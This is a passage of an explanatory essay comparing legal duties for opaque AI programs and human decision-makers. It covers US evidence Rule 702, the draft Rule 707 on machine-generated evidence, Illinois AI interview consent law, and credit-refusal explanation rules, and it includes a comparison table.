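US federal courts use Rule 702 to decide whether to admit a human expert's testimony. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. It must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993), judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether they accept it.

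Suppose a patient sues a hospital for missing a fracture and calls a radiologist to testify. If the radiologist says only that she knows a fracture when she sees one, the judge should exclude her opinion. Official guidance on Rule 702 says that experts who rely on experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for that conclusion, and how they applied it to the facts. In practice, judges have often been more lenient, and they admitted fingerprint evidence for decades before anyone had properly tested the examiners.

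An opaque program can face an easier test in court than a human expert. Suppose the patient has a program's report instead. If an expert bases her opinion on the report, Rule 702 covers it. But Furman writes that the rule does not clearly apply if the patient offers the report through a technician who ran the program and knows nothing about how it works. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that in civil cases, a party with an AI-generated financial projection currently usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on whether it is reliable.

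The advisory committee that Furman chairs proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's four conditions to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them. This would have held machines and human witnesses to the same standard, but it drew objections. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared that the rule would catch ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and other critics thought it would favour parties who could afford technical experts. The Department of Justice argued that existing rules were enough, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports, while lawyers on both the civil and criminal sides warned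 that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to warn the other side in advance. The explanatory note addresses opaque models directly:

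1. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable.
2. The note justifies this by comparison with human experts, who have to explain how their experience leads to their conclusions.
3. The party can overcome the problem by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

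The draft therefore starts from an explanationist standard but accepts a good track record in place of a missing explanation. This is arguably more generous to an opaque model than to an opaque radiologist, because the guidance for experts who rely on experience mentions no such substitute. A judge could still consider the radiologist's error rate under *Daubert*. The note is stricter toward the model in another respect. Because a lawyer can cross-examine the radiologist but not the program, the note advises judges to consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable.

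Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee delayed publishing the revised version for comment so that technical experts could examine it first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. When the committee heard from experts in October, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

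### Where the heavier duty falls

In Illinois, an employer who uses AI to analyse recorded job interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. None of these duties apply if a recruiter watches the recordings instead. American lenders, by contrast, must give the principal reasons for refusing credit whether an employee or a program made the decision, and federal guidance requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually used.

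| Decision | If a person makes it | If a program makes it | Heavier duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recorded interview in Illinois | Usually no explanation | Employer explains in advance how the AI works | Program |
| Refusing credit under the GDPR | No right to the clerk's reasoning | Company explains how it used the data | Program |
| Refusing credit in the US | Principal reasons | Principal reasons | Same |
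| Recommending treatment after a scan | Doctor explains material risks and alternatives | Doctor explains the same things | Same |
| Giving an expert conclusion in a US federal court | Must satisfy Rule 702 | May avoid Rule 702 if no expert presents it | Person |

Officials and judges don't fit neatly into the table, because they usually still have to give reasons for their decisions when they use a program. The GDPR and the AI Act can add duties concerning the program itself, so an automated public decision in Europe may need both a justification and an explanation of the program's role.

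The American credit rule comes closest to treating people and programs equally, but it is harder to enforce against people. A loan officer might sincerely give low income as her reason when the applicant's neighbourhood had influenced her more, much as the Plymouth doctors overstated the weight they gave family history. She would have broken the same rule as a lender whose program gave a false reason, but a regulator would be much less likely to detect it.
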